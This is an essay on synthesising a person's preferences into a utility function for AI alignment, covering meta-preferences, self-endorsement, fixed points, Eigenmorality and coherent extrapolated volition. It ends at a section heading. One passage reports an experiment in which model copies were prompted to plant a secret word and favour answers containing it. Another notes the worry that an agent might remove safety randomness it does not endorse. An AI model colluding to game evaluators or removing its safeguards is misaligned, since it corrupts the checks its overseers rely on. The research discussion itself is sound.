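# Self-endorsing meta-preferences and fixed points in preference synthesis

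## What preference synthesis is and how meta-preferences enter it

Preference synthesis combines one person's many, partly conflicting preferences into a single ranking of outcomes or a utility function, which gives every possible outcome a number, higher for better. The idea belongs to AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to pursue what people actually want. An AI that acts for someone needs a standard for comparing the results of its actions, and people's conflicting preferences don't directly provide one. People also have preferences about their preferences, called meta-preferences. They are glad to have some preferences and would drop others if they could. Most people would agree that a system serving them should take their meta-preferences into account, but this is difficult because some preferences are self-endorsing, meaning that they count in their own favor.

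### Why an AI cannot read a utility function off a person

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the University of Oxford, described the difficulty in early 2018 in *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*. His example is someone who likes eating bacon and wants to stay slim. Both desires are real. The person sometimes eats bacon, but also feels ashamed of it and takes steps to prevent it.

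Preferences can have gaps as well as conflicts. Armstrong supposes that the same person has never thought about liposuction. She has no settled view of it, so her opinion will depend on how someone describes it to her. She will oppose it if she hears that it lets lazy people cheat, and favour it if she hears that it lets efficient people optimise. Preferences also change. She may be firmly committed to slimming today, but anyone who knows her can foresee that the diet will become unpleasant and that she will settle on a more forgiving view of herself.

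Watching what a person does is not enough to establish what she prefers. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022), which Armstrong co-authored, cites a formal result he and Mindermann published in 2018 that observation alone cannot reveal both what an agent prefers and how rational it is. Someone who eats bacon for breakfast may want it and be choosing well, or may want above all to be slim and be choosing badly. An observer cannot tell which without assuming something about what counts as a mistake. Asking the person doesn't settle it either, because people do not always answer honestly and the phrasing of a question can sway them.

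A person has no finished utility function for an AI to copy. Someone has to choose how to build one from the person's separate preferences.

### The weighted sum

Preference synthesis starts with object-level preferences, which are about the world or one's own life, not about other preferences. Examples are a smoker's craving for a cigarette and her wish to climb the stairs without wheezing. Each preference has a weight, a number for how much it counts in the synthesis. Armstrong's weights run from 0 to 100. A preference gets zero if the person has no current opinion on the matter, and it can also get zero if she has considered and dismissed it.

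The simplest synthesis multiplies and adds. Score each outcome on each preference, multiply every score by the weight of its preference, and sum:

U(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + …

Here x is an outcome, u₁(x) is how well it does on the first preference, and w₁ is that preference's weight. In Armstrong's example constant indulgence scores 1 for bacon and 0 for slimness, and total abstinence the reverse. Add a middle course with made-up scores, and made-up weights of 40 for bacon and 60 for slimness:

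| Plan | Bacon | Slimness | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacon every day | 1 | 0 | 40 |
| No bacon | 0 | 1 | 60 |
| Bacon at weekends | 0.6 | 0.7 | 66 |

The compromise wins, although nobody designed the procedure to look for compromises. If the weights are changed to 20 and 80, abstinence beats weekend bacon by 80 to 68, even though the outcomes themselves are the same, so whoever sets the weights largely determines the answer.

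The starting weights are the weights before any meta-preference changes them. In Armstrong's *Full toy model for preference learning*, published by November 2019, the "person" is a robot that sorts blue eggs and red cubes into bins. The robot answers the same question in many phrasings, and the weight is the average strength of its answers, which can differ. Armstrong calls these questions one-step hypotheticals. They are short questions that reveal a preference without a long argument that could create one.

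A weighted sum assumes that all of a person's preferences fit on one scale. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) disputes this. It argues that some human values may be incommensurable, meaning that no exchange rate between them exists, and that a utility function leaves out this possibility. The objection is serious, but it applies to any method that produces a single number, whether or not that method uses meta-preferences, so it does little to settle how much meta-preferences should count.

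### Wanting to want

The idea that people have desires about their desires is much older than its use in AI. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the standard statement of it in a 1971 article. A first-order desire is a desire to do or not do something, and a second-order desire is a desire to have or not have a certain desire. Frankfurt thought that many animals have first-order desires but that only humans form second-order ones.

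Frankfurt then distinguished second-order desires in general from second-order volitions, which are desires that a particular desire be the one that moves you to act. A novelist who wants to feel a craving for tobacco so that she can describe it, but doesn't want the craving to make her smoke, has a second-order desire but not a second-order volition. Course notes from Pomona College quote Frankfurt as holding that second-order volitions, not second-order desires in general, are essential to being a person. He called a creature without them a wanton, a class that includes animals, young children and some adults. A wanton can reason well about how to get what it wants, but it doesn't care which of its desires moves it to act. Frankfurt's unwilling addict does care, since he wants not to want the drug he takes.

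The addict's second desire might have special standing because it is more truly the addict's own. Scanlon, discussing Frankfurt, separates two ways a desire could be truly someone's own: the person might have the right kind of control over it, or it might have the right role in her life and the right relation to her other desires. Preference synthesis relies on the second idea. It assesses a smoker's craving by whether the smoker's other preferences support or oppose it, rather than by whether the smoker chose it freely.

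"Meta-preference" is a broader term than "second-order desire". It covers any preference about which preferences one should have or how much they should count, including preferences about other meta-preferences. Steiner's *Meta-Preferences Are Weird* offers three readings of what "this smoker wants to quit" means in practice. It could mean that the smoker would take a pill that ended the habit; that he has the feelings and ways of talking that go with wanting to quit; or that, if someone were training a very capable AI to serve him, he would alter its code so that it did not count smoking among his real preferences. Steiner thinks these readings share a pattern but no common essence. This is awkward for preference synthesis, because the procedure needs a single number for the strength of each meta-preference and the readings can give different ones. For example, a man who constantly talks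 of quitting but would refuse the pill has a weak meta-preference on the first reading and a strong one on the second.

### How an endorsement changes a weight

An endorsement is the amount by which one preference raises the weight of another, or lowers it if the endorsement is negative. In his 2018 post, Armstrong writes it as a number between −1 and 1 and multiplies it by the weight of the endorsing preference, so a strongly held meta-preference changes other weights more than a weakly held one. A preference's adjusted weight is its starting weight plus the total change from endorsements, with a minimum of zero.

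Suppose a smoker's craving has a starting weight of 50 and his wish to breathe easily has a weight of 40 (all numbers are invented). If the two conflict outright, the weighted sum favours the cigarette. But if he also wishes not to want cigarettes, with weight 60 and an endorsement of −0.5 towards the craving, the craving's weight drops to 50 − 0.5 × 60 = 20, and the sum favours breathing easily. This changes only the AI's account of what to pursue on his behalf, and he still craves cigarettes as much as before.

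The floor at zero matters more in another case, where a manager feels an instinctive unease about applicants from a certain group and sincerely wishes to be rid of it. Say the unease has weight 30, the wish has weight 80, and the endorsement is −1, which gives 30 − 80 = −50. Without a floor, the AI would treat her unease as a reason to favour that group, when she only wanted the feeling to stop counting. Armstrong insists on this difference, treating "I want to be thin", "I want to be fat" and "I don't want to care about my weight" as three separate attitudes, of which only the last is a negative endorsement of the wish to be thin.

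It can be hard to predict from a meta-preference's weight how much it will change the utility function. Armstrong's sorting robot has one meta-preference that only preferences about the bins should matter, and another that eggs and cubes should be treated symmetrically. The first removes the entire part of the utility function concerned with objects on the conveyor belt, even though its own weight seems too low for that. It can do so because it acts on the weights of the two preferences that produced that part, and those weights were low. The second is too weak to make the robot treat eggs and cubes exactly alike, though it comes close.

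Meta-preferences can also be about one another, and then applying the endorsements once may not be enough. Suppose the smoker would also like to stop being so hard on himself, and this preference has weight 20 and an endorsement of −0.5 towards his wish not to want cigarettes. Each round applies all the endorsements using the current weights. In the first round, the wish falls from 60 to 50, while the craving falls to 20 because its adjustment still uses the wish's old weight of 60. In the second round, the adjustment uses the wish's new weight of 50, so the craving comes out at 50 − 25 = 25. A third round leaves all the weights unchanged, which makes them a fixed point of the procedure.

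This always happens when endorsements run in only one direction, as they do here, and it takes at most as many rounds as there are links in the chain. It is not guaranteed when endorsements form a circle, and the smallest possible circle is a preference that endorses itself.

Reaching a fixed point doesn't show that the result is good. Steiner compares a person who follows her meta-preferences to water running downhill. The water may collect in a nearby lake, where she is still recognisably herself and perhaps a little more consistent, or it may run all the way to the ocean, where many quite different people would end up and little of what each began with would remain. He is not sure the comparison is right, since people can change in jumps, but it explains why one might care how far the weights move as well as whether they settle.

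### Why let meta-preferences in at all

A designer could avoid all this by using only object-level preferences, but the procedure could then no longer distinguish biases from values. A plain weighted sum would treat the manager's unease as one more thing she wants, on the same footing as her wish to hire good people. Franklin and colleagues illustrate meta-preferences with just this sort of case, in which people have sexist or racist instincts that they desire not to have. Requiring formal consistency does not help, because a bigot's preferences can be perfectly consistent. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* points out that expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, gives no criteria for which preferences are acceptable.

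People largely agree about their own failings, which helps. In the discussion under his 2018 post, Armstrong observes that almost everyone regards anchoring (the pull of an arbitrary first number on later estimates) as a bias rather than a preference, and thinks people are less rational when drunk, though drink can also suppress other irrationalities such as social phobia. These judgements about which of our inclinations should count are, in effect, widely shared meta-preferences.

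Franklin and colleagues argue that asking what a person would want with full information, time to think and no pressure from others still relies on meta-preferences, because those conditions are themselves meta-preferences. Some people feel that their true preferences show in the emotional and hectic parts of their lives, and that calm reflection distorts them. I find this argument hard to answer, because a designer who insists on calm reflection replaces the person's meta-preferences with the designer's own.

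None of this means that meta-preferences should always prevail. Knobe (2024), in *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, starts from a woman called Sandra who craves heroin and wishes she did not. Many people feel that the craving is not part of her true self. Knobe then reverses the case and concludes that second-order desires are not what matters. If he is right, a desire's authority does not come from its order, and a synthesis should treat a meta-preference as evidence about what someone would stand by, to be weighed against other evidence. Franklin and colleagues similarly caution that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strongly held first-order one. For example, a vague feeling that one ought to be less sentimental is a poor reason to discount love for a child.

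### The problem of self-approval

The problem of self-approval took shape for AI in Armstrong's work of 2018 and 2019. His 2018 post, *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, aims for what he calls an adequate resolution of a person's values rather than an elegant one. The resolution should not lead to disaster by the person's current values, and any strong value or meta-value should strongly influence it unless the person's other values firmly oppose that value. A fuller research agenda followed in 2019. The Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human’s preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) presents it as a plan in which the AI does most of the work of inferring preferences, while people supply the assumptions, the definitions and the method of synthesis. A sympathetic commentary, *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong’s “Research Agenda v0.9”*, summarises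 the method as sorting preferences by level and combining them from the top down, with the procedure itself open to revision after each level.

If a preference's weight depends on how far existing preferences endorse it, a preference can gain weight just by endorsing itself. Suppose the manager also has a gut feeling that gut feelings deserve more trust than they get. This feeling endorses both itself and her unease about the applicants. A procedure that adds up endorsements would give both more weight, even though she has no new evidence and none of her other preferences supports them. To prevent this, Armstrong set every preference's endorsement of itself to zero, but preferences that endorse one another in a circle can still produce the same effect.

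There are five main views about what to do:

- A value system that approves of itself is the right place to stop, because a person has no better standard than the values that survive her own scrutiny.
- Preferences should not be allowed to support themselves, either directly or through others that they support.
- Meta-preferences should count only up to a limit, a cap on the share of the final weights that endorsements can decide.
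- Several stable outcomes are acceptable, and a procedure need not single out one of them as the person's true values.
- The check must come from outside the person's own endorsements, since a set of preferences can approve of itself and still be mistaken.

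## How a self-endorsing preference gains weight

Suppose the manager's gut feeling that gut feelings deserve more trust has a starting weight of 20 and an endorsement of 0.5 towards itself, and nobody sets that endorsement to zero. Each round adds half of the current weight to the starting weight, so the weight rises from 20 to 30, then 35, then 37.5, and settles at 40. In general, a preference with starting weight w and self-endorsement e ends at w/(1 − e). A self-endorsement of 0.9 would multiply the weight by ten. At 1, the top of Armstrong's scale, the weight would grow by 20 every round and never settle.

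Two preferences that endorse each other, but not themselves, gain just as much weight as one that endorses itself. For example, the gut feeling could be split into a preference for trusting first impressions and a preference for acting on instinct. If each starts with a weight of 20 and endorses the other at 0.5, both end at 40, the same doubling as before.

### A worked example

Only the proportions between weights affect how a weighted sum ranks outcomes, since doubling every weight leaves the ranking unchanged. Self-endorsement is therefore easier to follow in a model where the weights always add up to 1. The model below is an illustration with invented numbers. Its rule is simpler than the earlier formula because it drops the starting weights after the first round instead of adding them again each time.

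Each value has one unit of endorsement and splits it among all the values, itself included. A value's new weight is the sum of the endorsements it receives, each multiplied by the current weight of the giver:

new wⱼ = w₁E₁ⱼ + w₂E₂ⱼ + …

Here Eᵢⱼ is the part of value i's unit that goes to value j. The table of all these parts is the endorsement matrix.

Suppose a woman values care for her friends (A), with a starting weight of 0.9, and a rule that only what tradition approves counts (R), with a starting weight of 0.1. Half of A's endorsement goes to A and half to R, perhaps because her friends are traditional and caring for them makes her respect what they respect. All of R's endorsement goes to R, as its content requires.

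| Endorsement from | to A | to R |
|---|---|---|
| A (care for friends) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| R (only tradition counts) | 0 | 1 |

In the first round A receives half of its own 0.9 and nothing from R, which makes 0.45. R receives the other 0.45 and keeps its 0.1, which makes 0.55. Every later round halves A again:

| Round | A | R |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.78 |
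| 3 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

Suppose a friend falls ill on a day that tradition reserves for family. With the starting weights, an AI acting for the woman would favour visiting the friend by 0.9 to 0.1. After one round, it would favour staying at home by 0.55 to 0.45. After many rounds, it would give her friends no weight, even though she began by caring about them nine times as much as about the rule and has learned nothing new about friends or tradition.

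The starting weights don't affect the final weights. If A starts at 0.99 and R at 0.01, A still has about 0.03 after five rounds. The same happens even if A starts at 1 and R at 0, because A's own endorsement raises R's weight from zero.

*EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for scoring language models by their judgements of one another. It illustrates the method with a rotating judgeship in which each judge chooses its successor, and a model's score is the share of time it spends as judge. If the woman's values held the post in this way, A would keep it or pass it to R on the toss of a coin, and R would never pass it back. After enough choices, R would be permanent judge, however often A held the post at the beginning.

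R's self-endorsement only keeps R from losing weight. The weight R gains comes from A. If A also gave its whole unit to itself, A's weight would stay at 0.9 and R's at 0.1, so R would gain nothing by endorsing itself. But A does not need to give R much. If A kept nine-tenths of its unit and gave R the other tenth, A's weight would fall to 0.53 after five rounds and to less than 0.01 after fifty. A smaller share would slow this transfer, but R would still end up with almost all the weight.

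A's support for R need not reflect any liking for tradition, either. Caring for a friend may have no bearing on how much other preferences should count. The model still requires a full unit of support from each value, so the designer has to decide how to represent the lack of a view. An even split between the two values, which seems neutral, produces exactly the matrix above, and R ends up with all the weight. Assigning A's whole unit to A itself would leave the weights unchanged, but it would represent the lack of a view as complete self-approval.

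If the model adds the starting weights in again every round, A's share shrinks more slowly but still tends towards zero. On the old scale, where A starts at 90 and R at 10, A levels off at 180, while R eventually grows by almost 100 per round without limit. A's share is about 30 per cent after five rounds and under 2 per cent after a hundred. The starting weights keep a lasting influence only if each value's endorsements add up to less than a full unit, which is the idea behind a cap.

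### Two rival traditions

The outcome so far is extreme, but it is the same from every starting point. With a second value like R, the outcome depends on the starting point. Suppose the woman's parents come from different religious traditions, each with a rule that only its approval counts. Call the rules R and S. Each endorses only itself, while A keeps half its unit and gives a quarter to each of them.

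| Round | A | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Limit | 0 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

A's weight of 0.8 goes to R and S in equal parts, so R ends with 0.15 + 0.4 = 0.55 and S with 0.05 + 0.4 = 0.45. If R and S swap starting weights, S ends ahead by 0.55 to 0.45. When the two traditions require incompatible things, the AI follows whichever began with more weight.

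Any division of the total weight between R and S is a fixed point. Another round leaves weights of 0, 0.55 and 0.45 unchanged, as it does weights of 0, 0.9 and 0.1, or 0, 0.5 and 0.5. Applying the procedure again therefore cannot show which division is hers, because it leaves all of them unchanged.

The starting gap of 0.1 between R and S might mean very little. It could come from the phrasing of a question, or from which grandparents she had visited that month. Under this rule the gap stays at 0.1, so the error doesn't grow. But the traditions' combined share rises from a fifth of the total to all of it, so a small difference between two initially minor values comes to decide every case in which they conflict.

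### When the start does not matter

The Perron-Frobenius theorem, a result about matrices, explains why the final weights depend on the starting weights in the second example but not in the first. Golub (2025) states it for networks of any kind in *Spectral Methods in Microeconomics*. The theorem applies if every value endorses every other, directly or through a chain of endorsements. In that case, exactly one set of weights adding up to 1 is a fixed point, and every value has a positive weight in it.

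The fixed point is an eigenvector, a list of numbers whose proportions stay the same when a matrix is applied to it. The matrix scales the list by a number called the eigenvalue, which is 1 for these weights because the amounts distributed from each value add up to exactly one unit.

For example, if R gives a tenth of its endorsement back to A and keeps the rest, the weight flowing each way must be equal at the fixed point, so half of A's weight equals a tenth of R's. That gives A one-sixth of the weight and R five-sixths. A's weight approaches one-sixth from both of these starting points: from 0.9 it falls to 0.46, 0.28 and 0.21 in the first three rounds, and from 0.01 it rises to 0.10, 0.14 and 0.16.

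To reach the fixed point, the process must also avoid cycling. Suppose a person values spontaneity and discipline, and assigns each value's whole unit of endorsement to the other because she thinks each needs more of its opposite. Weights of 0.7 and 0.3 become 0.3 and 0.7, then keep alternating. Equal weights are a fixed point, but the process never reaches it from any other start. Golub's condition for avoiding such cycles is that the lengths of all the loops in the network have no common divisor above 1. A value that keeps even a little of its own endorsement forms a loop of length one, which meets the condition, so some self-endorsement can help the process settle. If spontaneity and discipline each kept a tenth, their weights would swing less each time and approach equality.

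Although this definition is circular, it has a unique solution. Golub compares it to the idea that the cool children at school are the ones whom the other cool children notice. There is no outside measure of coolness, but when everyone is connected, the pattern of attention determines everyone's relative standing. The uniqueness of the solution does not show whether that standing is deserved.

The theorem's condition fails when some group of values, called a closed group, endorses nothing outside itself. R and S are each a closed group of one. Any value that belongs to no closed group eventually loses all its weight, because some of its endorsement reaches a closed group and none returns. If there is only one closed group, it ends up with all the weight, whatever the starting weights. If there are several, they share the total in proportions that depend partly on the starting weights. The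 theorem still applies within each group, so as long as the group does not cycle, its members' endorsements of one another determine their final proportions.

People who rank web pages met this problem early. A page gains rank from the pages that link to it, and more from those that themselves rank highly. Grinnell College's *More Difficulties with the Simplified PageRank* (2007) describes a page U that links only to V, a page V that links only to U, and a third page T that links to U. The ranks are stable only if V's rank equals U's, and U's rank equals V's plus whatever T passes on. Both can hold only if T passes on nothing, which means that T's rank has already fallen to zero. Rank accumulates in U and V, a pair the article calls a rank sink, even though neither page links to itself.

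The same matrix describes how opinions spread. In the DeGroot model, people repeatedly replace their opinions with a weighted average of the opinions around them. Golub shows that in a connected network that does not cycle, everyone converges on one opinion, and each person's influence on it is that person's weight at the fixed point. The counterpart of R is someone who never changes their opinion. *Granular DeGroot Dynamics* (2021) considers a network in which everyone averages except for one automated account that never updates. In any finite connected network, everyone ends up with that account's opinion. This happens even if nobody finds the account persuasive or gives it much attention, because everyone else keeps updating and the account does not.

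### Two kinds of arbitrariness

These examples give two reasons to call an outcome arbitrary, and a procedure can remove one while keeping the other. The outcome may depend on the starting weights, as when R and S exchange places because their starting weights did. It may also depend on which preferences happen to endorse which. Only the second reason applies to the example with A and R. A designer who varied the starting weights there would get the same outcome every time, but R would still determine the whole synthesis because of the entries in the matrix.

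Small changes in those entries can matter a great deal. Keep A's even split and vary only how much R gives back:

| Share of R's endorsement that goes to A | A's final weight | R's final weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

None of these results depends on the starting point. But a designer would need to know, to within a few hundredths, how much respect for friendship, if any, the woman's respect for tradition includes. The designer might not be able to learn that by talking to her.

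The two kinds can also occur together. In the example with R and S, suppose A still keeps half its endorsement but gives 0.4 to R and 0.1 to S. R then receives four-fifths of what leaves A, and the same starting weights lead to final weights of 0.79 for R and 0.21 for S. Part of R's lead comes from its head start and the rest from A's preference for it.

A defender of the procedure could answer that the second kind is not arbitrary. The endorsements are the woman's own, so a result that follows from them follows from her, and the alternative is to impose someone else's. This is partly right. If her care for her friends really does rest on a shared tradition, R should gain from A's support. But R's gain depends just as much on R not endorsing A in return. A value that endorses others loses weight to one that endorses only itself, whatever the two values are about.

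The matrix does not distinguish a dogma from a matter of conscience, because it records how much each value endorses the others but not why. If R were instead a refusal ever to torture anyone, together with the conviction that no other consideration bears on the matter, the matrix and the weights in every round would be the same. Many people would be glad to see such a refusal hold firm against competing values, though fewer would want it to become the only thing an AI pursues for them.

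### Eigenmorality

The best-known attempt to draw moral conclusions from this mathematics ranks people rather than the values within one person. In his June 2014 blog post *Eigenmorality*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described an idea inspired by methods for ranking web pages. He defined a moral person as one who cooperates with moral people and refuses to cooperate with immoral ones. This is circular, as is defining an important page as one that important pages link to, and Aaronson proposed resolving the circularity in the same way. Everyone starts with equal credits and gains more by cooperating with others, especially those who already have many. Repeating this leads to the main eigenvector of the table of who cooperates with whom, and its entries are the people's moral scores.

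In *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, Armstrong lists the idea as one possible tool for handling values that refer to one another in a circle, but settles on a method that takes the values in order.

Aaronson's student Tyler Singer-Clark tested the proposal for his undergraduate thesis at MIT. He ran a tournament of the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two programs meet repeatedly and each can cooperate or defect every turn. He then scored the programs' morality in two ways. Eigenjesus measures niceness from 0 to 1, so cooperating never hurts a player's score. Eigenmoses measures it from −1 to 1, so a player gains by being harsh to bad players. The results were sensible enough. A program that always defected came last on both measures. One that always cooperated came first on eigenjesus but below the median on eigenmoses. A forgiving program that retaliates only after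 two defections came first on eigenmoses.

Aaronson then describes a case in which 98 per cent of the players are always nice to one another and always cruel to the remaining 2 per cent, whom they recognise by some trivial feature. The 2 per cent are nice to one another and cruel to the majority in return. Both measures rate the majority as almost perfectly good and the minority as almost perfectly evil. He notes that many people through history have thought of morality in this way, and that the result would make modern readers uncomfortable.

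In a group of 100 players, 98 are nice only to one another, and the other 2 are nice only to each other. Each player starts with one credit and counts as nice to itself, which keeps the figures round. Under eigenjesus, each member of the majority receives 98 credits in the first round and 9,604 in the second, while each member of the minority receives 2 and then 4. Both groups approve of themselves completely and differ only in size. Size matters because players do not have to split a fixed unit of endorsement. If they did, as in the one-unit model, each group would keep its original share.

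In Eigenmoses, each member of the majority scores 96 in the first round and each member of the minority scores −96, and later rounds only increase the size of these scores. But the scores would still satisfy the equation if every sign were reversed, making the minority good and the majority evil. The equation therefore divides people into two camps without determining which is good. The majority comes out as good because everyone starts with equal credit.

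Readers of the post quickly noticed this. One asked whether the method would just find the largest group of people who believe one another. A commenter on a forum thread, *Scott Aaronson on Google, Breaking Circularity and Eigenmorality*, argued that it would sort people into teams and count the members, which amounts to saying that might makes right. The same objection applies to preference synthesis wherever endorsements are not rationed. It is slightly worse there because the number of preferences a person has, unlike the number of people, depends on how finely the procedure divides them. If the procedure listed someone's respect for tradition under ten phrasings that all endorsed one another, that one preference would count as a group of ten.

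Aaronson accepted much of the criticism. In an update two days later, he highlighted the computer scientist Luca Trevisan's point that the measure cannot distinguish a crime syndicate that the majority hates for its crimes from an equally large ethnic minority that it hates merely for being different. Aaronson thought this could be fixed and offered a first attempt, in which a moral agent starts hostilities only against those it has good reason to believe are immoral. This seems right, but it requires information about who acted first and what they knew, which the original table did not contain. A similar fix for R would need information about why the woman holds to tradition, as well as how strongly.

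The post also discusses a political version, which Aaronson calls eigendemocracy, where people say whom they trust on a subject and the experts are calculated from their answers. He grants that if a public regards people with evil beliefs as its experts, as in Nazi Germany, the results will be evil, and he adds that ordinary democracy has the same weakness. He hopes links between groups will help. If some members of a majority are tolerant and the rest respect them, their standing gives a persecuted minority more influence. Such links mean that the majority is no longer closed, in the sense used above. R's endorsement of A is a link of this kind in the earlier table, where a tenth of R's unit was enough to keep a sixth of the total for friendship.

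A commenter called Rahul made what Aaronson considered the most serious objection to eigendemocracy. Ranking web pages by their links works because people have reasons for linking to a page other than raising its rank. If people declared their trust only to influence decisions, they could pick the outcome first and then name whichever experts favoured it. The same concern applies to endorsements between preferences, and we can test each one by asking whether it would exist if it had no effect on the weights. A's support for R might pass, since it reflects something the woman has noticed about her friends' lives. R's support for itself is less likely to pass, because it follows from the rule's content and would be there whether or not the rule deserved any weight.

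The circular calculation sometimes comes close to the right answer. Chang and colleagues, inspired by Eigenmorality, asked fifteen language models to judge one another's answers to difficult multiple-choice science questions, without telling the judges which answers were correct. The resulting ranking was only 12 swaps of neighbouring models away from the ranking by accuracy, and they estimate that a random ordering would come this close about once in 200,000 tries. The method assumes that models which do well are also better judges. This is plausible for physics questions, but the researchers doubt that it holds for every trait. A plain-spoken model may not be good at recognising plain speech, for example, even if a kind model is good at recognising kindness. Applied to preferences, the method would have to assume that a weighty value is a good guide to the worth of other values, and it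 is hard to see why a strong craving, for instance, would be.

The same researchers also tested a group that favoured itself. They began with three ordinary personas and added up to five copies of another, which was instructed to include a secret word in its answers and to favour any answer that contained it. The copies' scores rose rapidly as their number grew. The three original personas' scores stayed fairly steady, but the researchers held the average of those three scores fixed across runs, so this shows how the three stood relative to one another, not that they kept their share of the total trust. The copies sometimes failed to favour answers containing the secret word. The researchers expect that, with a more forceful prompt, the copies would dominate the ranking once they became a majority.

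## The view that a value system which approves of itself is the right place to stop

On one view, a person's values are in their proper form once they survive her own scrutiny. A formal model would represent such values as a fixed point. Defenders of this view don't claim that every fixed point is good, but they hold that no better test is available.

Their main argument is that any standard for judging values is itself one of somebody's values. Suppose a designer thinks the woman in the earlier example gives tradition too much weight, and corrects her weights in the name of fairness. She can ask why his idea of fairness should overrule her respect for tradition, and he can only answer with more of his own values. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) points out that any claim about what we should care about comes from a human brain. He doesn't think this makes the claim worthless.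 He concludes that the best he can do is take the answer he would give if he knew more, thought faster and were more the person he wished to be, and call that the right answer.

A second argument is that a value system which disapproves of itself is unstable. A smoker who wishes he didn't want cigarettes has a motive to change himself, so a synthesis that gives his craving full weight describes something he is trying to leave behind. The same problem arises for an AI that can alter itself. *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* describes the common worry that if designers make an agent safer by having it choose partly at random, a clever enough agent would remove the randomness because it serves none of its goals. The paper then argues that an agent can be built to want to keep the randomness. Both positions assume that a safeguard the agent disapproves of will not last. *Understanding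 Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies more generally when agents keep their properties over time.

Stability is a weaker reason to accept a value system than it seems, because cruel values can be as stable as kind ones. The woman's rule about tradition was perfectly stable once it had all the weight. Yet if someone had shown her those final weights at the start, when her friends had nine-tenths of the weight, she would presumably have refused them. A defender of this view needs to say whether it matters that the final values approve of themselves or that the person who began the process would approve of them.

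### Wholeheartedness and reflective endorsement

Harry Frankfurt came to this question because of a gap in his 1971 account. If a second-order desire determines which first-order desire is really mine, a third-order desire might be needed to determine which second-order desire is, and so on. The philosopher Gary Watson developed this objection in 1975, arguing that second-order desires are only desires, so being second-order gives them no special authority.

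Frankfurt's later answer was wholeheartedness. A person is wholehearted about a desire when she is satisfied with it, and in *The Faintest Passion* (1992) he explained satisfaction as the absence of any tendency to change one's condition. This definition is very close to that of a fixed point. Satisfaction requires no further act of approval, so the regress never starts. A wholehearted person can still feel contrary desires. For example, an addict who is wholly set against his craving still craves the drug and struggles against it, but his will is no longer divided.

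Some people also have no desire to change because they are tired or have never thought about it. Frankfurt tried to exclude such cases by requiring that a person's satisfaction come from her understanding of her own condition. A procedure that tests only whether the weights have stopped changing can't check this.

Christine Korsgaard's *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) traces a related idea, reflective endorsement, to David Hume. Hume thought that when our moral sense examines itself, it approves of its own origins and gains new force. This is an example of a self-endorsing preference gaining weight, and Hume saw it as a good thing. But he thought the understanding fails the same test, because it undermines itself when it works alone and by its own rules.

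Korsgaard applies the test to single motives. Someone who notices a desire can ask whether it gives her a reason to act. She answers by consulting an identity under which she values herself, such as friend or citizen. Korsgaard argues that all such identities depend on valuing oneself simply as a human being, and that nobody can consistently value her own humanity without valuing other people's. If this is right, every value system that survives complete reflection has a moral core, and the rule that only tradition counts would not survive.

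### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky's 2004 paper, written at the Singularity Institute, an early organisation for research on safe AI, is about what an extremely powerful AI should be for. He proposes that it should carry out humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, which is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were and had grown up farther together, insofar as their wishes then agree. The proposal covers everyone, but as part of it the AI has to work out each person's volition, which is preference synthesis.

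Yudkowsky's running example is a man called Fred. Fred asks for box A because he believes it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so giving him box A would not help him. In a harder case, Fred decides to kill a man called Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. An AI that can look inside Fred's mind finds that his true motive is hatred, that he believes hatred is never a proper reason to kill, and that he hopes one day to hate nobody. If he felt less hatred, he would be horrified by the plan. Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition because of Fred's own meta-preference.

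Two further clauses introduce the fixed point. The AI should extrapolate people's wishes as they wish it to, which means counting only the desires that they would want it to count. It checks whether Fred wants a desire included before it works out what Fred wants done. The AI should also interpret the result as people wish, which allows the procedure to rewrite or replace itself. Yudkowsky calls his proposal an initial dynamic, a first procedure for finding the one that people would prefer. It has to work well from the beginning, because there is nothing else to improve it.

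Yudkowsky also measures the extrapolation by its distance, meaning how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated volition to the person as she is now. At a short distance she would readily agree once she heard the explanation, while at a long distance she would find the result incomprehensible. He first proposed that as distance grows, the AI's permission to do things should weaken much faster than its permission to prevent them. If our remote future selves valued cheesecake enormously for reasons we can't follow, he writes, that would be a poor reason to fill our lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop people from destroying it.

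A rule of this kind would protect the woman's friends. The weights after fifty rounds are far from anything she would accept now, so the AI would be slow to act on them. But Yudkowsky demotes the rule later in the same paper, because he worries that built-in compromises would make it too hard for people to move from the programmers' first attempt to something better. He allows such rules in the initial dynamic only if they don't interfere with that move. Making the AI slower to act on distant values guards against a bad fixed point, but it also slows the approach to a good one.

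He also says that different satisfactory starting definitions may lead to different self-consistent end states, or may all lead to much the same one. *Time to Think about ASI Constitutions*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the proposal makes strong assumptions about how far values converge. Yudkowsky's partial reply, quoted in an encyclopedia entry also titled *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, is that the AI should act only on the coherent parts of a volition and keep options open where there are several end states. The essay also objects that even a coherent result could look alien or undesirable to people now. A defender has to reply that people now may be wrong, but the further the result is from what they value, the more they have to trust the procedure.

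### One mind at every level

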